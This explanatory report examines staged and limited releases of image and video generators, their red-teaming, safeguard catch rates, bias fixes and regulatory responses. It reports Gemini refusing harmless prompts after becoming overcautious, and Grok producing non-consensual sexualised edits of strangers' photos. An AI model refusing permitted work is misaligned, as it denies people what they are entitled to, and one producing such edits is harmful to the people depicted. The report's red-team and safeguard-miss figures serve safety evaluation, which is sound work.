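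Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI also monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no strong evidence that they had carried it out. It acknowledged that this monitoring would probably miss skilled groups such as state agencies.

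By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Other developers released larger language models before November, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 partly to give others an example of a completed staged release. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that weighing benefits and harms in advance was difficult, that every partnership needed its own negotiated contract, and that developers knew too little about each other's plans. The lack of visible misuse is only weak evidence that staging worked, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

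### Release as a gradient

Irene Solaiman later moved from OpenAI to Hugging Face and put the options in order. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the model
- gradual or staged release
- hosted access, through a website or app that the developer runs
- access through an API
- downloadable weights
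- fully open, with the training data and code as well

The more open a release is, the more thoroughly outsiders can study the model, but the less control the developer has over misuse. The developer separately chooses whether to restrict access to approved people, which Solaiman calls gating, and can do this for a website, an API or a download.

Staged release fits awkwardly as a level of its own because it is a way of moving between the other levels. OpenAI, for example, first offered DALL·E 2 through a website, then added an API seven months later. A plan should therefore name the level at each stage and the last level the developer intends to reach. If the plan ends with downloadable weights, the developer has to use the early stages to find faults in the model itself. If it ends with a hosted service, the developer can rely partly on checks it can change later.

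### Who chooses the testers

OpenAI gave unusually full figures for Sora, a video generator released in December 2024. The *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that red-teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generated videos, and that more than 300 artists and other users in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests in nine months. Partly because of the artists' complaints, OpenAI let paying users download videos without a visible watermark, but kept hidden data about each file's origin.

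The artists came from many countries but had similar interests. People who make films for a living want fewer restrictions and cleaner files. A woman whose former partner might use the tool to make a fake video of her has different interests, and she is unlikely to apply for early access. Company-run programmes also tend to leave out people who don't speak the company's language and critics the company would rather not invite.

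Testers who want to keep their access also have a reason to soften their criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early testers, so that they don't have to fear losing access over unflattering results. Without such a board, a developer can have a lot of influence over testers. OpenAI's contract with its GPT-2 research partners required them to report every four weeks and to submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. They also needed OpenAI's approval to publish. The company could refuse only on safety grounds, which gave the researchers some protection, but it decided what counted as a safety ground.

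A developer without a neutral board can still draw names from the waiting list at random, guarantee testers access for the whole stage regardless of what they publish, and pay organisations that represent likely victims to take part. However, a random draw represents only the people who signed up. Inviting more people makes a leak more likely, which matters most when testers receive the weights.

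### What to switch off, record and let people report

A developer can limit what a model does as well as who uses it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says that when Sora 2 launched by invitation in September 2025, users could not upload any videos, or any images showing a photorealistic person. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026) dates the company's new rules to 23 March 2026. By then, users could upload pictures of people if they declared that those people had consented. A declaration is easy to fake, so the protection depends mainly on the extra checks that OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes for videos made from these pictures. Adding one function at a time makes it easier to tell which change caused a new problem.

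For each request, the developer should record the prompt, any rewritten version of it, the model version, the safety classifiers' scores and the result. When a tester reports a fault, staff can search these records for similar cases and later check whether a fix worked. The records can be private or embarrassing, so testers need to know what the developer keeps, for how long, and who can read it. Suspected CSAM needs its own legally approved procedure.

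Sora 2 had a reporting function in the app, and OpenAI combined automated checks with human review to look for patterns of misuse. But that function is little help to someone who appears in a fake picture and has no account, so a limited release also needs a public reporting form and staff who can respond quickly.

### How many images a stage needs

Suppose that a model has a serious fault that appears once in 100,000 images. If *p* is the rate of the fault and *n* the number of images, and the images are a random sample of ordinary use, then

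chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Images made | Chance that the fault appears at least once | Expected number of appearances |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 15,000 (Sora's red-teamers) | 14% | 0.15 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 500,000 (Sora's early users) | 99% | 5 |
| 3 million | Almost 100% | 30 |

A team that makes 10,000 test images will therefore probably miss the fault, but the public will see it about 30 times in the first 3 million images. By the same formula, if 10,000 images contain no fault, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,300, at the usual 95% confidence level.

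Testers also have to notice the fault and report it. If they report only one in ten appearances of the fault, the developer needs 3 million images instead of 300,000 for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report.

Red-teamers search for faults on purpose, so their prompts are not a random sample of what users will write. A fault that ordinary users meet once in 100,000 images might turn up in a red-teamer's first hundred. For the faults they look for, 15,000 of their images can be much stronger evidence than the table suggests. But even a million images may provide no evidence about a fault that depends on a prompt none of them would write, such as a request in a language they don't speak. The red-teamers' failure rate will also usually be much higher than the public's, so the developer cannot use it to predict how often the public will see harmful images.

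The number of people in a stage matters, as well as the number of images they make. Sora's early users made about 1,700 requests each on average, and one person's requests tend to resemble each other. If only one person in 1,000 would ever ask for something that triggers a fault, a random group of 300 has a 26% chance of including such a person, however many requests the group makes. A waiting-list stage with 10,000 people making 50 images each would be a much better test for this kind of fault than 300 people making the same total.

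### Deciding when to go on

The developer should write down what would stop the next stage before the current one begins, because by the end of it a launch date and a marketing plan will make stopping harder. OpenAI's condition for GPT-2 was vague. In August 2019 it planned to release the full version within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. It did not specify how much misuse, or what kind, would change the plan.

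A more definite set of rules might look like this:

| Result during the stage | Decision |
|---|---|
| The model produces a sexual image of a child | Close access, report it as the law requires, and find the cause before reopening |
| Testers find a new kind of serious fault | Stay at this stage, fix it, and start counting images again |
| The model does worse than its predecessor on a fixed set of harmful prompts | Do not go on until staff have explained and corrected the difference |
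| Testers have made too few images to detect the rate of faults that the developer wants to rule out | Extend the stage |
| None of these | Add more people or a new function, but not both at once |

A fixed set of prompts is useful because the developer can run it again after every change, but a limit such as "under 1% unsafe" means little without the details of the test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's standard mode made 685 forbidden images from 3,112 prompts written to provoke them. The safeguards missed 27 of these images, so the company's image service would have shown an unsafe picture for 0.9% of the prompts. When OpenAI used Images 2.0 as the baseline for its successor later in 2026, this rate was 1.64%. Different prompts or a different way of grading could explain the change, so a model might meet a 1% limit on one test and exceed it on the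 other.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also shows how small the counts behind a safety comparison can be. On prompts for sexual images, the share of unsafe pictures that would have reached users fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with the main version of Images 2.5. These percentages would fit a set of 193 prompts, so the fourfold drop may be a change from four unsafe pictures to one. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in the share of unsafe pictures shown to users was statistically significant.

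Before releasing weights, the developer has to test the model with its prompt and output checks off, and again after some fine-tuning, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the checks or fine-tune it. Black Forest Labs had an outside firm, Cinder, test early, intermediate and final versions of its models for their ability to produce CSAM and intimate images of people without their consent. Cinder ran the same tests on other companies' leading open models to show how much risk a new release would add to what was already available. This comparison makes sense because withholding a model protects nobody if a more harmful one is freely available. But if developers only have to match their rivals, the standard may never improve, so the rules should also set a fixed limit on risk.

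### Three decisions in 2022

Three companies with powerful new image generators made very different choices about release in 2022. Google withheld its model, Imagen, and gave the training data as one of its main reasons. Google had trained Imagen on about 460 million image-caption pairs from its own collections and 400 million from LAION-400M. It had filtered part of this data, but an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in LAION-400M. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper that introduced Imagen, adds that the text encoder had learned from unfiltered web text. In small internal tests, the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when drawing professions.

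Google released neither Imagen's code nor a public demonstration. This kept the model from harming the public, but outsiders could judge it only by what Google chose to publish. Google's researchers recognised the problem and said they would look for a way to balance outside auditing against the risks of open access.

Stability AI went from a limited test to open weights within weeks. More than 10,000 people tried Stable Diffusion through the chat service Discord, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* says they were making 1.7 million images a day. ActuIA reports that the company announced access for about 1,000 researchers on 10 August 2022 and released the model publicly on 22 August. According to Solaiman, someone leaked the weights 12 days after Stability AI first gave people access to a hosted version, so the company may not have controlled the move to open weights.

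At 1.7 million images a day, testers would have encountered the hypothetical one-in-100,000 fault about 17 times daily. Stability AI had plenty of images, but 12 days left researchers little time to study the weights and the company little time to retrain the model. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. The public also received a slightly later version than the researchers did, with about 30,000 more training steps.

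ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that the model had drawn ethical objections before its public release because it lacked DALL·E 2's filters against pictures of public figures and toxic content. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards, both of which relied on users' cooperation. The licence made users responsible for using the model legally and ethically, and a safety classifier was on by default but users could easily adjust it.

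OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 on its own servers and began with a limited preview, so it could watch how people used the model, change the checks and close accounts. Outside researchers could not inspect the weights or training data. But OpenAI did learn from outside users, unlike Google, and it could still withdraw the model, which Stability AI could not do.

### Why nobody can recall weights

Each download is a complete working copy. The developer can delete the original file and put stricter terms on the next version, but it has no access to the computers that hold the copies. A court may order a particular person to stop using a copy, but only after someone has found out who has it.

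High running costs can limit who uses a model even when its weights are public. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, a very large language model from Meta, took at least eight graphics processors at about $25,000 each. Stable Diffusion didn't have this barrier because it ran on a single consumer graphics card with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. Requiring approval to download the weights doesn't keep the model from unapproved users either, since one approved person can pass the file to anyone.

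By contrast, a company that keeps all the copies of its model and hosts it can withdraw it with a single decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, which it hosted, on 12 May 2026.

### The case against staging

Staging delays the benefits of a model, sometimes for little protection. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 nine months after the first, although several groups had already replicated the model. OpenAI argued that the delay gave researchers time to work on detection and the public time to become more sceptical of what it read. This argument is convincing only if the new model can do something that existing ones can't. A long delay for an image generator no better than those already available would keep it from users while protecting almost nobody.

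Critics also object that staging gives the company too much power. The company decides who benefits first and which pictures are unacceptable. Solaiman points out that views on sexual content, for example, differ between cultures, and large Western companies would make these decisions for users everywhere. Publishing the criteria and letting a neutral board choose the testers would help, but if the board is voluntary, the company still decides how much power it has.

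The most serious objection is that limited access reduces outside scrutiny. Researchers were able to find CSAM in LAION-5B and hateful captions in LAION's datasets because LAION had published the datasets. Nobody outside OpenAI could have searched DALL·E 2's training data in the same way. Researchers using a hosted service may also be unable to tell whether the model never learned to draw something or a filter is hiding the result.

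A developer can partly answer this objection by giving independent researchers the weights, or an unfiltered API, under a contract that guarantees their right to publish. This would still exclude researchers who cannot get a contract. But if the weights are already open when outsiders find a fault, it is too late to correct the copies in use. For a model that will eventually be open, a staged release that gives researchers this access is therefore better than immediate publication. The case for keeping a model closed indefinitely is weaker, because the loss of scrutiny would be permanent.

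### How developers stage releases now

OpenAI now opens some image models to almost everyone at once. In *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with API access*, Mitchell (2026) reported that Images 2.0 reached ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API together in April. The only restriction was that certain users alone could get outputs that use OpenAI's "Thinking" tools. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 describe automated tests and continued monitoring, but no preview for a limited group.

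In effect, each model's users test the safeguards for the next one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) says that the company's 2025 image generator benefited from lessons learned with DALL·E and Sora. This works well for problems that earlier models already had, but less well for new abilities. OpenAI warned that, without safeguards, the greater realism of Images 2.0 could make deepfakes more convincing, and users of a less realistic model could not have fully tested that risk.

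The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* describes how work with internal safety teams, including red-teaming, informed Google's decisions. In 2025 Google also let the public try an earlier model before launch without knowing whose it was. TechCrunch's *Google Gemini's AI image model gets a 'bananas' upgrade* reported that the model appeared as "nano-banana" on LMArena, a site where people compare the outputs of different models. Anonymity makes the comparison of quality fair, but testers can't easily report a harmful picture to a developer they can't identify.

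Sora 2 started with invitations, but *OpenAI's Sora 2 is putting safety and censorship to the test* (Newsio, 2025) reports that the app was third on Apple's App Store chart within days. Invitations can spread very quickly, so a developer who wants to keep a stage small has to cap the number of users and the number of images.

Black Forest Labs stages its releases partly by version. When it launched FLUX.2 in November 2025, it kept two versions on hosted services and offered the weights of a third, called [dev], for download. TestingCatalog's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX.2 image models* reported that a smaller open version would follow. People who want the [dev] weights have to request access on Hugging Face and accept a non-commercial licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX*.

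Black Forest Labs released the hosted versions and the [dev] weights together, so it had to rely on testing before the launch to decide whether to release the weights, and could not use what the public found in the hosted versions. *FLUX.2 dev*, the model's documentation, describes repeated tests by outsiders, further safety fine-tuning in response, and then a separate decision on whether to release.

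## What limited releases have found, what they missed, and how developers responded

A limited release helps only if early users find something useful and the developer acts on it before giving more people access. OpenAI's 2022 preview of DALL·E 2 is the best-documented example for an image generator, though most of the figures come from OpenAI itself.

### Who tried DALL·E 2 first

In February 2022, OpenAI asked 23 outside researchers to red-team the model. One of their main suggestions was to let only trusted users try it at first, and OpenAI did so, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). The preview opened in April to about 400 people, for non-commercial use only. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* lists them as 200 OpenAI employees, ten creatives, a few researchers and 165 "company friends",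 who included board members, a few Microsoft employees, and friends and family of staff. About nine in ten of the early users therefore had some tie to OpenAI.

OpenAI sensibly kept the group small so that people could review the pictures and study possible misuse. But employees and their friends have little motive to abuse the company's product, so their good behaviour was poor evidence of how strangers would behave.

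OpenAI then widened access in much larger steps:

| 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|
| February | 23 outside red-teamers |
| April | About 400 trusted users |
| From May | Up to 1,000 more people a week from the waiting list |
| From July | 1 million people invited from the waiting list |
| September | Anyone who signed up |

At 1,000 people a week, OpenAI could have admitted only about 9,000 from the DALL·E waiting list before July, when it announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* that it would invite a million. By September, more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

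### What OpenAI knew before the preview

OpenAI published "Risks and Limitations" alongside the preview. VICE's *The AI that draws what you type is very racist* reported the document's finding that "CEO" produced only white-looking men in business suits. The document also showed biased results for lawyers and flight attendants, which Vox reproduced. OpenAI therefore knew about the model's best-known fault before the early users started using it.

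The preview helped OpenAI more with fixing this fault than with discovering it. Early users flagged additional examples of sensitive and biased images, which OpenAI says helped it design and evaluate a correction.

In the same document, OpenAI acknowledged that even a harmless preview, however limited the access, shows rivals what is possible and may lead them to invest more. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some of the company's own researchers were keen to release DALL·E 2 because others were catching up. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion four months after the preview began, though nobody can tell whether the preview hastened that release.

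### What the flag rates measure

By 18 May, about six weeks into the DALL·E 2 preview, users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that fewer than 0.05% of the images users downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations of the content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible. The confirmed violation rate was therefore below about 0.015% of downloaded or shared images, or one in 6,700.

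This rate covers only pictures that users downloaded or shared, and Jang does not say how many there were. If users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, at most 1,500 would have been flagged and 450 confirmed as violations. The 30% measures precision, but OpenAI published no estimate of recall, so the number of unflagged violations is unknown.

OpenAI had also asked users not to share photorealistic pictures with faces. Jang believed this request limited harm, and it probably did, but it also kept some of the riskiest pictures out of the count. A low violation rate also doesn't show whether the model is biased, because pictures of male chief executives break no rule, no matter how many the model produces.

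Reviewing by hand could not continue at higher volumes. At the same rates, 2 million images a day would bring up to 1,000 flags daily, so reviewers could face as many flags in 36 hours as in the first six weeks.

During the preview, OpenAI improved its text filters and its automated detection of violations. To make deceptive pictures harder to produce, it also began rejecting uploaded images with realistic faces and attempts to create the likeness of public figures. The ban on uploading faces addressed a risk that drew wide public attention four years later, when xAI let people edit photographs of strangers.

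### The diversity fix of July 2022

In July, shortly before inviting a million people, OpenAI announced a new technique to make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applies when a prompt describes a person, such as a "firefighter", without giving a race or gender. OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked, but users soon figured it out.

New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes how unfinished prompts exposed words that the system was adding to users' requests. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked DALL·E 2 for "a person holding a sign that says", and it drew a Black woman with a sign that read "BLACK". A similar request produced a woman with a sign that read "FEMALE". The system had probably added these words to the end of the prompts, and the model had drawn them as the text of the sign. OpenAI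 then confirmed to the magazine that it added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, "with weights based on the world's population".

OpenAI's evidence that the fix worked was an internal evaluation in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. If that figure is a ratio of two percentages, at most 8.3% of answers were favourable before the change, but the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. OpenAI did not report either percentage, the number of users or the prompts. The figure measures users' impressions, not whether the people in the images matched any real population, whether the images still fitted what users had asked for, or whether the model itself had become less biased.

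### Why changing the prompt leaves the model as it was

Suppose that a model draws a woman for 3% of requests for a "CEO". The system now adds "female" to a share *q* of those requests and "male" to the rest. The share of women in the pictures becomes

share of women = *q* × P(woman | "female CEO") + (1 − *q*) × P(woman | "male CEO")

If the model follows the added words, the first probability is 1 and the second is 0, so the share of women is *q*, which the developer can set to 50% or any other value. The model's own tendency, P(woman | "CEO") = 3%, does not appear in the formula because the model never receives the plain request. The system doesn't change that tendency, so if the developer turns the system off, or publishes the weights without it, the share goes back to 3%.

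The model still fills in the rest of the picture from what it has learned about the added word. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 system card gives two examples. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park changed the park as well as the man's ethnicity. In a concert scene, calling the guitarist "Asian" made the model draw the violinist beside him as Asian too, but calling him "African" had no such effect. A prompt rule can therefore produce the intended mix of people and still surround them with stereotypes.

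Changing prompts still has advantages. A developer can introduce the rule without retraining the model, adjust it when users complain, and give people varied pictures immediately. Reweighting or adding training images changes the model itself, but it takes much longer, and the developer has to know which images to add.

Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that the method was "a sticking plaster" because it made the system seem less biased without changing the culture that had produced the data. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute said that the lack of transparency made it hard for the public to assess a model's quality. An outsider who tests a hosted generator sees only the combined output of the model and the rule, so they could easily credit the model with a balance that comes from the added words. OpenAI declined to give New Scientist access to run its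 own tests.

### What early users found in DALL·E 3

OpenAI again used a limited release for DALL·E 3 in 2023, giving access to a small group on ChatGPT and some trusted users on Discord. Outsiders can trace the resulting changes more easily this time, because OpenAI published results from before and after some of them.

An analysis of more than 100,000 requests found about 3,500 images of public figures, some of whom the user had not asked for by name. OpenAI added refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a classifier that removes such images after generation. It then tested the launch version on 500 artificial prompts that requested public figures, and none of the images showed one. Of 500 prompts from the trial that had seemed likely to produce public figures, about 0.7% still did, the safeguards refused 62.8%, and the rest produced images without public figures.

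Testing with real users' prompts thus revealed a weakness that testing with artificial ones had not. This is good evidence that a trial is useful, although the numbers are small. A clean result on 500 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%, so the two sets may differ less than they seem.

OpenAI also used pictures from the trial to test a classifier for sexual images. An early version caught 73.5% of them and the final version 93.9%. The biggest improvement was on 64 difficult images, many of which were harmless except for a small area. The early version caught one and the final version 50. OpenAI had trained the final version on harmless pictures with a sexual image pasted over a fifth of the area, and on others with a harmless image pasted there, so that it could not rely on pasted edges. The classifier also scored three sections of each picture separately. On a separate general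 test, the share of harmless pictures it wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

The correction for bias was less thorough. The people in the trial's pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to describe people more diversely when it rewrote users' prompts. OpenAI scored how well the rewritten prompts met its guidelines, and the new instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second rewrite by another language model raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0 because the second rewrite would have made the system slower and more complex.

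Rewriting prompts also caused new mistakes. Given a prompt for tiny potato kings ruling a land of potato farms, the system added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to the crowd of potato citizens. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2023 that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning and add people who did not belong in the scene. Google made the same kind of mistake in February 2024, with much more damaging results.

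### Gemini's false history

Google added an image generator based on Imagen 2 to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024. Users found that it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and seemed to refuse requests for white people, as Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported. The pictures went viral about three weeks after the launch, and on 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

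Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, gave two causes the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

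A rule that only checks whether a prompt names a race would treat "a Viking" and "a firefighter" the same way. To handle both correctly, a system has to distinguish descriptions like "a Viking", whose historical context already implies who the people were, from those that leave it open. Gemini made the mistake that such a rule would make, but it may not have used one, since Raghavan does not specify whether Google's tuning changed the model, the prompts or both.

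Raghavan also does not say what Google tested before the launch, and he mentions no limited preview, so the reason the testing missed the problem can only be inferred. Google may have checked mainly that ordinary prompts produced a variety of people, which earlier generators had failed to do. A feature can pass that test and still draw a diverse German army of 1943. A fair test would also include prompts for which variety is wrong and prompts that name a group, such as Raghavan's example of "a white veterinarian with a dog". Detecting the model's growing caution would require repeated testing, because a test before launch cannot reveal a later change.

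In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming". That suggests he thought the existing processes and testing were inadequate.

A small preview could probably have found the fault. Even if only one request in 1,000 had been for people from a particular place and period, a trial with 10,000 requests would have included about ten. But a tester with ties to the company might have hesitated to complain about race. In August 2024, Google again allowed pictures of people, at first only for paying subscribers who wrote in English.

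### Testing ChatGPT Images 2.0 before its release

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 without a limited preview, relying on its own tests instead. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) describes giving the model prompts written to produce forbidden pictures and measuring how many of those pictures each safeguard caught. One safeguard checks the prompt and another the images. OpenAI tested a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request and can use tools before drawing.

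| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The thinking mode produced forbidden pictures less than a third as often as standard mode, because OpenAI had trained it to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture. But the safeguards missed one in eight of the forbidden pictures it made, compared with one in 25 in standard mode. As a result, forbidden pictures would have reached users almost equally often in the two modes.

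Two checks together also protect somewhat less than their separate results suggest, evidently because some requests are hard for both. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 forbidden pictures. The prompt check caught 60 of these and missed 27. At its usual catch rate of 77.2%, it would have missed only 20.

OpenAI used an AI grader to decide which pictures were forbidden, taking the consensus of ten of its judgements. Repeating a judgement reduces random mistakes, but if the grader does not recognise some kind of harm, it will pass the picture every time. Early users could report harms that the grader missed.

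The tests uncovered a danger that previews of earlier models could not have revealed. OpenAI asked for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a beginner make dangerous substances like biotoxins. A bioweapons expert judged a few accurate enough to be of some help. In 2023, red-teamers had found little risk of this kind in DALL·E 3, partly because its scientific diagrams were wrong.

OpenAI responded by applying a new biological safety policy to every input and output. It used 772 images to test the monitor that enforces this policy, and said the monitor's precision and recall were comparable to those of its text systems, but gave no figures. For Images 2.5 in September, OpenAI adapted its biology tests for language models by having the generator write its answers inside a picture. The new models stayed below the company's threshold for high risk, but OpenAI kept the precautions.

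The results for Images 2.5 also show how much a hosted service can depend on safeguards outside the model. On prompts seeking sexual images, the main version produced a safe image 10.4% of the time, and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. On hateful prompts, 87.7% of the results were safe without any blocking. Most of the protection against sexual images therefore came from checks that would not come with the model if its weights leaked.

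### Grok and the photographs of strangers

The most serious recent case involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Users could type a request under any photograph on X, and Grok would produce a realistic altered version, as JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X* explains. Many used it to digitally undress women and girls without their consent. Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) cites reports of an estimated 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, thousands of which appeared to show minors. DALL·E 2's users took six weeks after its release to make that many images of all kinds.

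X at first put the responsibility on users. At the start of January 2026, it warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*, X then restricted the tool to paying subscribers and later, under pressure from European regulators, added safeguards meant to stop Grok from undressing real people.

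Like an early release stage, restricting a tool to paying subscribers reduces the number of users, and it also makes them easier to identify. But it doesn't select people who are likely to report faults, and subscribers can still use the tool to undress people in images without their consent.

No one needed a preview to discover this risk. OpenAI had blocked uploads of realistic faces in 2022, and only months before had launched Sora 2 without uploads of photorealistic people. Editing tools need this kind of restriction because filtering the training data does little to protect the person in the photograph when the user supplies the likeness and the model only has to generate a body. A limited trial could have shown how often people would attempt this and how well the safeguards worked, but the company would still have had to decide to withhold the function.

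The Gemini and Grok releases became famous because they failed in public. Releases to everyone that go smoothly get much less attention, so these two cases cannot show how often skipping a preview ends badly. The DALL·E 2 preview also cannot show whether previews prevent such failures, because OpenAI did not release the same model to a comparable public without one.

### What regulators did about Grok

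In Britain, Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over reports of undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. Ofcom can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

The European Commission followed on 26 January, announcing in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions in the EU. The investigation therefore concerns the company's preparation as well as the pictures. Bellissens's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require X, as a very large platform, to assess and reduce such risks. The law does not prescribe a staged release for this purpose. An official told reporters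 that X's new measures had not convinced the Commission.

Five months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated pictures still on the Grok platform. Fixing an image generator doesn't remove the pictures it has already made, so the company also has to find and delete those.

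In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom (2026) published an update on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening the case.

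## What released models still get wrong

A preview reveals the faults of only one model, so researchers give many finished models the same prompts and count the errors to find out whether image generators in general are improving.

### Newer open models produce more unsafe pictures

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues surveyed 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. They reused the prompts from their training experiments, nine in ten of them meant to produce harmful pictures, and classified the results with LlavaGuard. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm rose fastest, while nudity stayed flat.

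Newer models tended to have a higher unsafe share, but some did better than older ones. The rank correlation between release date and unsafe share was 0.58, where 1 would mean every model did worse than all earlier ones. The survey is weak evidence about ordinary use because so few of its prompts were harmless. But many of the prompts came from sites such as Civitai, so real users do write requests like these.

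Developers may be filtering less. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that data curation has lagged as developers race to build bigger and better models. But in their survey, nudity stayed flat while the other categories rose. Weaker filters alone should have raised nudity most, because in their controlled experiments it responded strongly to the training data, while hate and self-harm hardly responded. The researchers suggest that developers kept filtering sexual content and neglected the other categories. That could explain why nudity stayed flat, but steady neglect would not make the other categories rise.

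Another explanation is that newer models are more capable. An old model prompted for a cruel scene may produce a blur that no classifier would flag, while a new one draws the scene. The rise seen after harmless fine-tuning in the controlled experiments fits this explanation, but tripling the model's size had no such effect, so size alone is an unlikely cause.

Company policies may also be narrower than the test. A developer that aims to prevent only illegal pictures, such as CSAM and intimate images made without consent, could do so and still score badly with LlavaGuard, whose nine categories include weapons and disasters. Friedrich's employer, Black Forest Labs, stands to benefit from this explanation, because the outside tests it commissions focus on those illegal pictures.

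Researchers could separate the three explanations with different evidence:

- To test for weaker filtering, developers would have to publish the unsafe fraction of their training data, measured with one shared classifier. If it has not risen, filtering is not the cause.
- To test for capability, people could judge whether each picture shows what the prompt asked for. If old and new models have the same unsafe share among the pictures that follow the prompt, the old models were simply failing to draw what users wanted.
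- To test for narrower policies, researchers could score the pictures again under each company's published rules. A flat trend under those rules would support this explanation.

Only the first test needs the developers' cooperation. The survey covers models that anyone can download, but in October 2026 researchers reported that they could still get nude images from leading hosted services too.

### Who appears when the prompt doesn't specify

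In 2023, studies led by Federico Bianchi and Sasha Luccioni found that image generators reproduced gender and racial stereotypes about occupations. More recent audits still find such bias, though its direction varies between models.

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable. Each model generated 400 images per prompt, 3,200 in all, and face-analysis software labelled the people in them.

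| Prompt, followed by "photorealistic" | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% |

Across both models, 61.5% of the people were women. Anyone who saw only that total would think the imbalance was mild. An auditor who used only the word "someone" in prompts would conclude that OpenAI's model favours women. A useful audit therefore needs to test several wordings and report each model's results separately.

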